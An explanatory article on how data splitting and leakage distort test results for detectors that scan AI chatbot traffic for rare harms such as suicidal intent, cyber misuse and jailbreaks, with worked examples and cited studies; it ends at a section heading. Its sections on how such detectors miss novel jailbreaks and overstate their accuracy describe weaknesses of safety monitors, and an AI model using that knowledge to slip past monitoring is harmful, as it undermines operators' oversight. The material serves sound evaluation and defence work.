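# Data splitting and evaluation leakage in rare-harm detectors for AI systems

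## Rare-harm detectors, windows and units

A rare-harm detector is a program that searches an AI system's traffic for harmful events that make up a very small share of it, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or messages with signs of suicidal intent. When it flags something, operators may block a reply, send the case to a reviewer or show the user a helpline. Before they rely on the detector, they need to test it on examples that people have labelled to learn how much harm it misses and how often it flags something harmless. Data splitting divides those examples into a part that developers use to build the detector and a part that they hold back for testing. Leakage occurs when training includes information that the detector would not have in the use that the test represents, and this changes the measured result.

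One such detector runs on Claude.ai, the chatbot site of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic said in December 2025 that a small model scans active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts, and that when it flags one, a banner appears with ways to reach human support. The model also flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. "Harmful" therefore means only that a case meets the operator's definition, which may be broad. Anthropic's description included no figures for how many cases the model misses or wrongly flags.

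### Three kinds of detector

A probe works on the inside of the model that it monitors. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each of its layers it computes a long list of numbers for every token, the activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to find cyber misuse in the prompts that users send to its Gemini models. The simplest of them computes

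score = (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ

where n is the number of tokens in the prompt, xⱼ the activations at token j, and w a list of weights that the probe learns from labelled examples. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. Averaging has a drawback, since a short harmful passage in a long prompt hardly moves the mean. For that reason one of the team's later designs takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest.

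A fine-tuned text classifier takes the text itself as input. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, made such classifiers from open Llama and Gemma language models. They replaced the final layer, which normally produces the next token, with a simple classifier and trained the whole network on labelled examples.

A prompted language model needs no such training. The developer writes an instruction, adds the text to it and reads the verdict in the model's reply, as Kramár and colleagues did with three Gemini models. To get a graded score, McKenzie and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to two possible continuations, one rating the text high-stakes and the other low-stakes.

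McKenzie and colleagues tested all three kinds on detecting high-stakes interactions, where a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. With each detector set to flag 1% of the low-stakes cases, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best of the other detectors found 55%. The probe used about a million times less compute. Developers can also combine the kinds. In one combination that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe's result is final when its score is very low or very high, and a prompted model classifies everything in between. This missed fewer attacks than the prompted model alone, though the error bars were wide, and it used that model for fewer than 10% of prompts.

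### Windows and units

In an invented conversation of 40 messages, a user writes the odd-numbered messages and a chatbot writes the even-numbered ones. The user works night shifts in a hospital, types without capital letters, wants help with a job application and repeatedly mentions her dog Biscuit. In messages 31, 33 and 35 she writes that she does not want to go on living. In message 37 she asks whether dogs settle well with a new owner.

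Each message in this conversation is a window, the piece of data that the detector scores at one time. The conversation is the unit, the larger thing that the windows come from and share traits with. Here the shared traits are the night shifts, the missing capitals, the job application and the dog, none of which has anything to do with suicide.

In other detectors, the window is a span of tokens, a few turns of a conversation, or one step of an agent (an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions). The unit can also be a user account, a whole agent run, or a source prompt from which someone generated many examples. For example, McKenzie and colleagues created their training data by having the language model GPT-4o invent situations and then write queries for each one in varying tones, lengths, languages and styles. Two queries about the same situation belong to the same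 unit even if they have no sentence in common. Units also nest. If the hospital worker comes back the next day, she starts a second conversation under the same account.

Message 37 is hard for any detector that scores each message separately, because the question about the dog looks harmless without message 31. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the same problem in real traffic, where a request can look ordinary by itself but mean something else after earlier signs of distress, which may be in separate conversations. The choice of window also affects the labels, because someone who labels one message at a time would mark message 37 as harmless, while someone who reads the whole conversation would not. In this example, the labellers read the whole conversation and mark four of the 40 messages as harmful.

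### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide their labelled examples into three sets. They fit the detector on the training data; for a probe, this means finding the weights. They use the validation data to choose between versions of the detector and to set the threshold, the score above which it flags a case. Once those choices are final, they use the test data to estimate how the detector will do on new cases. When examples are scarce, developers often use cross-validation, in which they split the data into parts and check the detector on each part in turn after training it on the others.

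Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in traffic unrelated to cybersecurity. They then reported the same weighted sum on the test data. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. They drew the validation and test data from different distributions to avoid tuning the thresholds to the test distribution.

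A prompted model needs separate validation and test data even though nobody trains it, because somebody still has to choose the wording of the instruction. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to theirs and saw no significant improvement. Any texts a developer uses to compare wordings are in effect validation data, and reusing them in the test will tend to overstate how well the chosen wording performs.

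### Window splits and unit splits

Suppose a developer has three labelled conversations and wants to use about a quarter of the messages for the test. To keep the table small, this example omits validation data. Conversation A is the one with the hospital worker. A window split assigns windows to training or test regardless of which unit they come from. A unit split puts all windows from a unit on the same side.

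| Conversation | Messages | Harmful messages | Window split: training / test | Unit split: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 | 31 / 9 | 40 / 0 |
| B | 24 | 0 | 17 / 7 | 24 / 0 |
| C | 16 | 1 | 12 / 4 | 0 / 16 |
| Total | 80 | 5 | 60 / 20 | 64 / 16 |

The figures for the window split show one possible outcome of a random draw, but nearly every draw would split conversation A between training and test. If each message has a three-in-four chance of going into training, the chance that all 40 do is 0.75^40, or about one in 100,000. Leakage arises when, for example, messages 31, 33 and 37 go into training and message 35 goes into the test set. The test set then includes a message from a person whose despair, typing habits and dog all appear in the training data.

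The unit split avoids that, but the developer can only move whole conversations. The test therefore has 16 messages instead of the 20 she wanted, and only one is harmful. If the draw had put conversation B into the test instead, the test would have had none, and she could not have measured how many harmful messages the detector finds.

Some papers call window splits record-wise, segment-based or row-level, and call unit splits subject-wise, grouped or patient-level. It helps to check which unit a paper means. A rule that no prompt may appear in two sets, like the one at Google DeepMind, keeps each prompt whole, but under that rule alone, two prompts from the same user or template can still end up in different sets.

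### The confusion table

In another invented example, a detector scores 200,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. Each message falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and whether the detector flagged it.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,999 | 2,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 197,901 | 197,921 |
| Total | 100 | 199,900 | 200,000 |

Four measures follow from this confusion table.

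- Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Many papers use the word recall for it.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags: 1,999 of 199,900, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful: 80 of 2,079, or 3.8%.
- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are harmful: 100 of 200,000, or 0.05%.

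So even if a detector catches four out of five harmful messages and wrongly flags only one in a hundred harmless ones, about 25 out of every 26 flags are false alarms. Sensitivity uses only the harmful messages, and the false positive rate uses only the harmless ones. Precision depends on both, so it falls as harm gets rarer even when the detector does not change.

Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, is of little use here, because the detector scores 99.0% in the table and a program that never flagged anything would score 99.95%. The number of flags is also a poor measure of prevalence, because the detector flagged just over 1% of the messages, about twenty times the share that is actually harmful.

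Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the operator raises it, the detector might flag only 200 harmless messages but catch only 55 harmful ones. Precision would rise from 3.8% to 22%, while sensitivity would fall from 80% to 55%. A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the same trade-off in the company's own monitoring, which has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. The footnote compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

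### Prevalence depends on what one counts

In the three conversations above, five of the 80 messages are harmful, so the prevalence by message is about 6%. Two of the three conversations contain at least one harmful message, so the prevalence by conversation is 67%.

The gap also exists in real traffic. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT counted both by weekly active users and by messages.

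| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (users); suicidal ideation or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use slightly different definitions. The figure for users covers conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The figure for messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide without a plan. Because the definition for messages is broader, using a single definition for both would probably show a gap wider than the threefold one in the table.

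If the two figures shared a definition and a period, their ratio would mean that an affected user sends, on average, a third as many harmful messages in a week as the average user sends messages of any kind. If the average user sent 30 messages a week (an invented number), an affected user would send an average of ten harmful ones. The looser definition brings in other users, so the true figure is lower by an unknown amount. Still, a random sample of harmful messages from a service like this probably contains many from the same people.

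OpenAI calls the estimates an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially. It notes that because these events are so uncommon, small differences in measurement can shift the numbers considerably. It gave no error ranges. Newer figures are hard to find. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, has no new estimates, and neither does its May 2026 post on context. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% figure, which comes to 1.35 million people a week at 900 million weekly users. By September, weekly users had passed one billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At an unchanged rate, that would be more than 1.5 million people a week, but nobody outside the company can check whether the rate has changed.

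Developers choose how common harm is in a test set. McKenzie and colleagues balanced theirs so that half the cases were high-stakes. MentalHealthBench is a public set of 1,215 synthetic conversations for judging how models respond to users. Emergencies make up 28.3% of it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, and its developers caution that its mix of topics does not match how often those topics come up in ChatGPT. Adding more harmful cases makes sense because a random sample of 1,215 weekly users would contain, at OpenAI's rate, about two with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But a detector's precision on such a set applies only to traffic with the same share of harm.

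## How a window split lets test information into training

Test information can get into training in five ways. Overlapping windows, unit fingerprints and inherited labels leak it when windows from the same conversation end up in both training and test. Copied examples and choices a developer makes after seeing the test data can leak it even when all windows from each conversation stay on the same side of the split.

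### Overlapping windows

Many detectors score a message together with the messages before it. Cutting the hospital worker's 40 messages into windows of five, and moving forward one message at a time, gives 36 windows, each of which shares four of its five messages with the next. In general, if windows have length L and each starts s steps after the one before, two consecutive windows share

(L − s) / L

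of their content, provided that s is no larger than L. Here that is (5 − 1)/5, or 80%. Message 35 appears in five different windows, and a window split will usually put some of them in training and others in the test. The detector can then learn the text of message 35 along with a label, and the test partly measures whether it remembers that text.

With sensor readings or tokens, developers can move the window in much smaller steps. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained models to use a smartphone's magnetic readings to identify which stretch of a mine its carrier was walking through. In one setting, each window held 700 readings and started one reading after the previous window, so neighbouring windows shared 99.86% of their content. With a random split, most test windows then have a near-duplicate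 in the training set, and a model can classify them using what it memorised from those near-duplicates.

The team also compared settings that differed only in the step. Under a random split, raising the step from 2 to 20 lowered precision by a median of 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raising it from 2 to 100 lowered it by 0.256. Some of that loss may come from having less training data, because a longer step produces fewer windows. Platte and colleagues could put a limit on this effect only when the step changed from 1 to 2, where it came to about 0.01.

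Windows share no content if the step between them is as long as the window. The network-intrusion detector in *ST-GAT* (2026), for example, takes windows of 20 connection records and moves forward 20 records each time. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026), a paper on predicting machine faults, describes another method, which is to cut the raw signal into chunks, assign whole chunks to training or test, and only then make windows inside each chunk.

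Separating the text may not be enough for a probe, because a left-to-right language model computes the activations at each token from that token and the ones before it. If a developer runs the whole conversation through the model and then splits the activations, the activations for message 35 can contain information about message 31.

### The fingerprint of a unit

Suppose instead that each message is its own window, so no text appears twice. A detector can still recognise the unit by the missing capitals and the dog. It can also recognise a unit by its topic or its system prompt, the standing instruction that an operator gives a model before a conversation starts.

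A fingerprint changes the test result when it also predicts the label. In conversation A, 10% of the messages are harmful, whereas OpenAI's estimate for all ChatGPT messages was 0.05%. A detector that had learned only to recognise this user could therefore rate any of her messages as 200 times as likely as average to be harmful. That rating would be accurate in the test, even if the detector could not recognise despair in anyone else's words. Recognising the user improves the test result more when harm is rarer elsewhere.

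Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, start from a standard way of writing such dependence:

y = x·β + δⱼ + ε

Here y is the outcome for one window of unit j, x the window's features, β the weights shared by all units, δⱼ a shift shared by all windows of unit j, and ε random noise. If training includes some windows from unit j, a model can estimate δⱼ and apply it to that unit's other windows. For a new unit, the model has no data for estimating the shift, so the usual practice is to set it to its average, zero. A window split measures performance with δⱼ partly known, which is a fair test only if the detector will be used on the same units.

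A search for duplicate records will not find this leakage. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a public archive of time-series datasets, checks separately for identical series and for subjects, devices or recording sessions that appear on both sides of a split. If the documentation does not show whether the two sides share any of these sources, the audit lists the split as unknown.

Repeating the split many times and averaging the results does not help either. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) points out that the scores may come out nearly the same each time because every split puts signals from the same subjects in both the training and test sets. The small spread can make the estimate look trustworthy, even though it measures performance on subjects seen in training rather than on new ones.

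### Inherited labels

Labelling every message takes time, so a developer may label whole conversations and give each window the label of its conversation. All 40 messages in conversation A then count as harmful, including the 36 that a careful reader would find harmless, so Biscuit perfectly predicts the harmful label in this dataset.

One detector might flag only the four messages in conversation A that a careful reader would mark as harmful. Another might flag anything about night shifts, job applications or the dog, and so flag all 40 messages. Against the inherited labels, the first has a sensitivity of 10% and the second has 100%. A developer who relied on a window split would keep the second detector, which recognises the hospital worker by these topics. It would probably miss a suicidal user who talked about other things.

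Under a unit split, a detector gains nothing by recognising her, but the labels remain wrong. The careful detector would still have a sensitivity of 10% on conversation A, because 36 of the windows labelled harmful contain no harm.

### Copies and synthetic examples

Harmful examples are scarce, so developers often make more by duplicating the ones they have, asking a language model to reword them, or using SMOTE, which creates new examples by interpolating between the features of similar existing ones. If they do this before they split the data, versions of the same example end up in both the training and test sets.

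Suppose a developer has five harmful messages, gets 20 rewordings of each, and puts a random fifth of the 100 rewordings in the test set. For each rewording in the test set, on average about 15 of the other 19 rewordings of the same message are in the training set. The report would list about 20 harmful test cases, but the test would measure only whether the detector recognises new wordings of the same five messages. Since the developer did not reword the harmless messages, the error is mainly in the measured sensitivity.

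The remedy is to split the data before generating any extra data from it. In the study of machine faults, SMOTE runs on the training data only, and the validation and test data keep their natural mix of classes. *ECPO* (2026), a paper on training models to rank candidates, describes a similar procedure for text. It assigns whole documents to training, validation or test, and drops any window that mixes documents from different sets unless it can remove the stray documents. It then generates altered negative examples and extra prompts from the training windows only.

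Unintended copies can also end up on both sides of a split. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) reports an audit of three collections of infant sound recordings, all with splits that kept groups of recordings whole. Even so, one collection had 13 pairs of recordings with identical sound but different files, because someone had exported them again. Comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's exact contents, cannot find such pairs. Another had five pairs of clips from one long recording of laughter, and the clips in each pair started a second or two apart.

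The same can happen with chat data. Two people might paste in the same jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training), with one of them adding a greeting. A split by user account can then put one version in the training set and the other in the test set.

### Choices made with the test data in view

Before training a classifier, developers often compute something from the data, such as the range of each feature or a list of useful words. Suppose a developer picks the 100 words that best separate harmful from harmless messages, using all the data, including the test messages. Among thousands of words, some will occur only in harmful messages by chance. Words that do so in the test messages are more likely to make the list, which inflates the detector's test score with coincidences that will not recur in new messages.

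*ST-GAT* describes a comparison by Bouke and Abdullah, who ran six types of classifier on three network-intrusion datasets, with and without preprocessing that used the test data. Accuracy was higher but unreliable when preprocessing used the test data, and some algorithms were more sensitive to this leak than others.

Choosing the threshold on the test set also leaks test information. Suppose the test set contains one harmful message from each of ten people, and the developer sets the threshold just below the lowest of their scores. Sensitivity on the test is then 100% by construction. If the ten are a random sample, a harmful message from an eleventh person is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven. It has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring lowest, which would put it below the threshold or only just above it. The expected sensitivity on new people could therefore be as low as 91%.

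A unit split does not prevent any of this, so the developer still has to make each of these choices on training or validation data. That precaution is weaker with a window split, because a threshold she tunes on message 33 in the validation data will also tend to suit message 35 in the test data.

### How often a test window has a sibling in training

The chance of exposure is easy to work out. Suppose each window goes into the test with probability q and into training otherwise, independently of the others, and that a unit has m windows. A test window from that unit has m − 1 siblings. The chance that all of them are in the test as well is q multiplied by itself m − 1 times, so the chance that at least one is in training is

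1 − q^(m−1)

| Windows in the unit | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 99% | 96% | 75% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 99.84% | 94% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

Even very short conversations are therefore almost certain to be exposed at the usual test shares. Five-fold cross-validation has a test share of q = 0.2 in every round.

A window's neighbours in the same conversation matter most when windows overlap. A window in the middle of a conversation has two neighbours, so with q = 0.2, at least one is in training 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²). The window just before it is in training 80% of the time.

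Harmful siblings are of special interest for a rare-harm detector. Replacing m with the number of harmful windows in the unit gives the chance that a harmful test window has a harmful sibling in training. Conversation A has four harmful windows, so the chance for each one in the test set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The chance is zero for conversation C, which has only one harmful message.

In *The Neighbour's Label*, Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to a 2019 study by Tanaka, Takayama and Arase, which cut 1,155 conversations into 212,367 overlapping windows of five utterances and randomly assigned 80% of them to training. The study's model predicted the type of the next utterance and received the correct types of the earlier ones as input. The utterance to be predicted for a test window is also part of the next five windows, so its correct type appears in at least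 one training input with probability 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. Amini and colleagues could not measure how this affected the published results because they had neither the original code nor a list of which windows were used for training and which for testing.

They also reviewed 78 studies from 2019 to 2026 that used windows of dialogue. Four split the data by window, 46 kept dialogues whole, six mixed the two methods, and 22 were unclear. The unclear cases were concentrated in counselling and medical data, which are also the closest to the data a detector of suicidal intent would use. The 78 studies were not a complete or random sample, so these shares may not hold for the field.

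### An experiment with the neighbour's label

Amini and colleagues created the leak themselves and measured its effect, because exposure alone does not show that a score is wrong. Their task was to predict the next utterance's dialogue act from the five utterances before it. A dialogue act is a label for what an utterance does, such as asking for information or making an offer. They used three public collections: SGD, in which crowd workers reworded simulated conversations with a digital assistant; STAR, in which one crowd worker played the assistant for another; and AMI, a set of recorded meetings. The official splits of all three keep each dialogue or meeting whole.

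When the window before a test window is in the training set, the model trains on its label. That label is also right for the test window if the speaker continues the same act (a "continuation" in the paper), but wrong if the act changes (a "transition"). A model that copies the label of the neighbouring window should do better on continuations and worse on transitions.

To test this, the team trained two versions of a simple classifier on counts of words and word pairs. They trained one only on windows from other dialogues. For the other, they replaced some of those windows with windows from the dialogue under test, keeping the amount of data the same and the mix of labels nearly the same. They picked the replacement windows at random, so a given test window had its predecessor in the training data in some of the five repeats and not in others. The team could then compare results on the same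 test window with and without its predecessor in training.

| | SGD | STAR | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of continuations | 13.5% | 9.9% | 23.2% |
| Effect of the predecessor on continuations | +0.029 | +0.129 | +0.221 |
| Effect of the predecessor on transitions | −0.013 | −0.049 | −0.072 |
| Continuation gain removed with the adjacent windows | 93% | 84% | 84% |
| Window split minus dialogue split, all cases | −0.009 | −0.031 | +0.041 |

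The SGD figures use a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1. The STAR and AMI figures are changes in the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct act. On AMI, the predecessor raised that probability by about 25% on continuations and lowered it by about 7% on transitions.

Several controls point to the neighbour's label as the cause. Purging the two adjacent windows from the exposed training data removed 84–93% of the continuation gain, while purging the same number of other windows with the same labels changed it by at most 2%. An earlier window from the same dialogue that didn't overlap the test window had no detectable effect on continuations. Shuffling the labels of the exposed windows within each dialogue eliminated the gain on SGD and AMI. About a quarter of it remained on STAR, where the assistant's replies follow templates and a shuffled label is often correct by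 chance.

The average over all cases hides most of this. If π is the share of continuations, the overall effect is

π × (effect on continuations) + (1 − π) × (effect on transitions)

With the AMI figures, this is 0.232 × 0.221 − 0.768 × 0.072, or about −0.004. The calculation is rough because the two effects come only from windows whose predecessor was in training in some repeats and not in others. An ordinary window split also exposes more than the predecessor. When Amini and colleagues ran one, the average rose on AMI but fell on SGD and STAR. Leakage can therefore lower a score, and a developer who compared only the averages on SGD or STAR might have mistaken the leaky split for the stricter test.

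The size of the effect depended heavily on the type of model. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the most similar training examples and uses their labels, gained 0.201 on SGD continuations, about seven times as much as the word-count classifier. Results for RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on the task, were inconclusive in all three collections. On STAR continuations, its estimated gain was 0.040, with a 95% interval from −0.042 to 0.120, which is consistent with no effect and with one nearly as large as the word-count classifier's. On AMI, RoBERTa gained from training on windows from the same meeting, but not detectably from training on the adjacent window. Amini and colleagues did not test probes.

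A prompted model can copy from a neighbouring window even without training. Developers often use software to pick the few labelled examples most similar to the case at hand and put them in the prompt. Searching by word similarity in a pool that included the test dialogue placed the preceding window among the four chosen examples for 97.6% of SGD cases and 99.3% of AMI cases. Searching with a neural text encoder did so for 43.2% and 83.9%.

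They then gave the word-based selections to two seven-billion-parameter language models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Both models again tended to do better on continuations and worse on transitions, although some of the separate estimates were too uncertain to exclude zero. On AMI transitions, the models wrongly repeated the previous act 34–38% of the time, compared with 10–15% when the pool left out the test meeting and others with the same participants. Overall accuracy changed by only −0.05 to +0.04. Both models did worse on the AMI task than a rule that always repeats the previous act, and stronger models might copy less.

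### The first harmful message

None of these experiments involved harmful messages, so we can only infer how their results apply to a rare-harm detector. The first harmful message in a conversation is a transition, because the message before it was harmless, and later harmful messages are mostly continuations.

Suppose a detector only repeated the correct label of the hospital worker's previous message. It would miss message 31, catch messages 33, 35 and 37, and wrongly flag message 39. Its sensitivity would be 75% with one false alarm, even though it could never detect the start of a crisis. In real use it would detect nothing, because nobody would supply the correct labels.

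A real detector copies only partly, if at all. The more it copies, the more a window split should raise its score on later harmful messages and lower its score on the first one, where a helpline banner would come earliest. Transitions made up most of the cases in the three dialogue collections, but in rare-harm data nearly every window is harmless and follows another harmless one, so the average score would show little of the loss.

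This inference has a weak point. Message 33 comes after message 31 and is also harmful, so having it in training could pull the prediction for message 31 toward the correct label. Amini and colleagues expected the following window to help on transitions, but it did not. However, only 7–20% of transitions in their data had the same act as the next case, whereas harmful messages may well come in runs. Their results therefore don't show which pull would be stronger.

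If every window instead inherits the label of its conversation, the label never changes within a conversation, so copying the label of a neighbouring window from the same conversation always gives the right answer.

### When shared data does no damage

Dependence between training and test data distorts a result only if the model can use it in the test in a way that it could not in practice. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019), by Rabinowicz and Rosset, worked this out for linear models, and Yuval and Rosset extended it to other models and to classification. Cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate if test cases are related to the training data in the same way as future cases will be. If they are not, the amount by which it understates the error is, for many common error measures,

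(covariance of prediction and label in the test) − (covariance of prediction and label in use)

where the prediction first goes through a function that depends on the error measure. Covariance is a measure of how far two quantities move together. If shared data brings predictions closer to the labels in the test than they will be in use, the difference is positive and the detector looks too good. If a model copies labels that are mostly wrong, the difference can be negative and the detector looks too bad. A model that cannot use the shared data has the same covariance in both places, and the estimate is sound.

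Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, give an example from forecasting. An autoregressive model predicts each value in a series from the values just before it, for instance

yₜ = ρ·yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where ρ is a fixed weight and εₜ the part of today's value that yesterday's does not explain. Suppose a random split puts Tuesday in the test and Monday and Wednesday in training. The model receives Monday's value as an input anyway, in the test as in real use. All that remains to predict is Tuesday's error, and if the errors are uncorrelated, those for Monday and Wednesday give no clue to it. Under these conditions, Bergmeir and colleagues show, developers can use ordinary cross-validation with random parts. In their experiments it compared well with holding out the end of the series.

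It is essential that the errors are uncorrelated. They become correlated when the model leaves out something that persists from one day to the next, and the neighbouring days then reveal part of the answer. An R function that carries out the procedure therefore also tests for correlated errors. Its help page, reproduced in Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, warns users not to rely on the result if the test finds any, because the estimated error may be too low. As a remedy, *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes leaving a gap in the training data on either side of the test point.

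Lusompa (2025) argues in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* that some bias remains in finite samples even when the errors are uncorrelated. Tuesday's error is part of Tuesday's value, which is the input for predicting Wednesday, so it affects the weights that the model learns from the training data. The bias disappears as the series gets longer, but Lusompa does not estimate how large it is in shorter series.

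A detector that scores single messages probably does not meet the condition. If the hospital worker expresses despair in an unusual way, a detector that misses message 33 is likely to miss message 35 for the same reason, so its errors are correlated within the conversation. With message 33 in training, the detector can learn her phrasing and catch message 35 in the test, an advantage it would not have with a new user.

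## Which use of a detector each split represents

Whether a split is right depends on how the detector will be used. The condition in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* compares test cases with future cases, so developers cannot check it until they decide whose messages the detector will score and when. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) make this point about medical data in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. Diagnosing new patients, following known patients over time and moving to another clinic each need a different split. For a rare-harm detector, there are four uses to consider.

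| Use | What is new when the detector scores a message | Split that represents it |
|---|---|---|
| New users from the same population | The person | Unit split |
| Later messages from users already in the training data | The date | Each user's past in training and future in the test, with a gap between them |
| New sources or attack families | The kind of text | Source hold-out: a whole dataset, attack family or text generator stays out of training |
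| The same service at a later date | The date and some of the people | Everything before a cut-off date in training, everything after a gap in the test |

The window split is missing from this table, and a model from Yuval and Rosset helps to explain why. They divide the shift that a window shares with other windows into two parts:

δ = u + s

Here u is the same for all of a person's windows, and s is the same for all windows from one day. In chat data, u might reflect the hospital worker's typing habits and mentions of her dog, while s might reflect a news story or a jailbreak that has just spread. The detector can estimate u only if the training data include that person, and s only if the data include that day.

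| Situation | Person's shift (u) | Day's shift (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Use on a new person, new day | Unknown | Unknown |
| Use on a known person, new day | Known | Unknown |
| Test with a window split | Known | Known |
| Test with a unit split | Unknown | Known |
| Test with a split by date | Known for some people | Unknown |

Under a window split, the training data usually include other messages from the same person and from the same day, so the detector can estimate the effects of both. This matches a use in which people label a random part of an archive and the detector labels the rest, but few operators build a detector for that. A unit split keeps the test users' messages out of the training data but not other messages from the same day, so it can still overstate performance if harmful messages change from week to week. To exclude both, a developer can test only on messages that held-out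 users sent after the training data end.

### New people, new sources and later dates

A unit split gives a fair estimate for new users only if they resemble the users in the data. Labelled data often come from accounts that an earlier detector flagged, and a unit split of such data represents only new accounts that the earlier detector would flag.

Even when each unit is kept whole, units from the same source can appear in both training and test. Baygin and colleagues note that data from several medical centres, mixed across training and test, cannot support a claim about a new centre. To test such a claim, whole centres have to be left out of training. A jailbreak detector could, for example, be trained without any role-play attacks and then tested on them.

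In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how fast a detector goes out of date. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Testing only on data from the first weeks would not have shown this increase.

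The speed of that decline is uncertain. The team could not test on a provider's own traffic because of privacy restrictions, so they combined public collections. They simulated the timing for one collection by sampling jailbreaks for each day in proportion to their user votes on a jailbreak-sharing website. The data also cover only single-message attacks written by people and end in 2023.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own predicted labels, which cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An operator who plans to retrain should test the same way, by training on everything up to a given week, testing on the next week, and repeating this for each later week. This weekly test does not replace a source hold-out, because ten months of traffic may contain few completely novel attacks. Piet and colleagues point out that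 self-labelling fails on such attacks, though it works when attacks change gradually.

### Training on a unit's past and testing on its future

Some systems are used on the same people whose data they were trained on. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, recommend unit splits for models that read brain recordings, but make an exception for uses such as brain–computer interfaces, where training and testing on the same person can be acceptable. Similarly, a chat service whose reviewers have confirmed a crisis in an account's earlier conversations might want a detector that works well on that account's later ones.

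Suppose the hospital worker's account has labelled conversations from January to June. The developer could train on January to April, leave out May and test on June, keeping each conversation whole.

Research on predicting epileptic seizures uses the same design because many of its models serve a single patient. *Bispectrum Features and Multilayer Perceptron Classifier to Enhance Seizure Prediction* used 30-second windows that did not overlap, but still assigned the whole hour before a seizure to training, validation or test as one block, because the classifier might otherwise learn how neighbouring windows resemble each other rather than what precedes a seizure. Where dates were available, *On the performance of seizure prediction machine learning methods across different databases* put each patient's first seizures into training and the later ones into the test. A single split wastes data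 when each patient has few seizures. *Removing artefacts and periodically retraining improve performance of neural network-based seizure prediction* describes a rolling version, which tests on the next seizure, adds it to the training data, retrains and repeats until no seizures remain.

The gap between training and test data keeps the same text from appearing in both. If windows of length L start s steps apart, the developer has to drop at least ⌈L/s⌉ − 1 windows at the boundary, where the brackets mean rounding up. For windows of five messages that move one message at a time, the developer has to drop at least four. A longer gap is necessary when a mood or topic persists for days, because a message sent an hour after the training data end is easier to classify than one sent a month later.

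Labels also take time to arrive. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, calls this delay verification latency. It arises because investigators promptly check only a small set of transactions. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system* therefore places a delay period between the training and test periods. If reviewers need three weeks to label a conversation, a detector in use never has labels from the last three weeks, so the test should leave a three-week gap after the training data.

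The same rule applies to anything the developer computes from the data. *Personalized modeling of stress and blood pressure reactivity using mobile health data* describes features that use only information from before each prediction. But each participant had so little data that the later period served for both tuning and final evaluation, so the paper calls its results exploratory.

A random window split fails here, even though the same people are supposed to be on both sides, because the detector can train on messages sent after the ones it is tested on. If a user's message 33 is in the test set, her message 35 may be in the training set, but a detector running when she sent message 33 could not have learned from message 35.

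### The 2017 dispute in GigaScience

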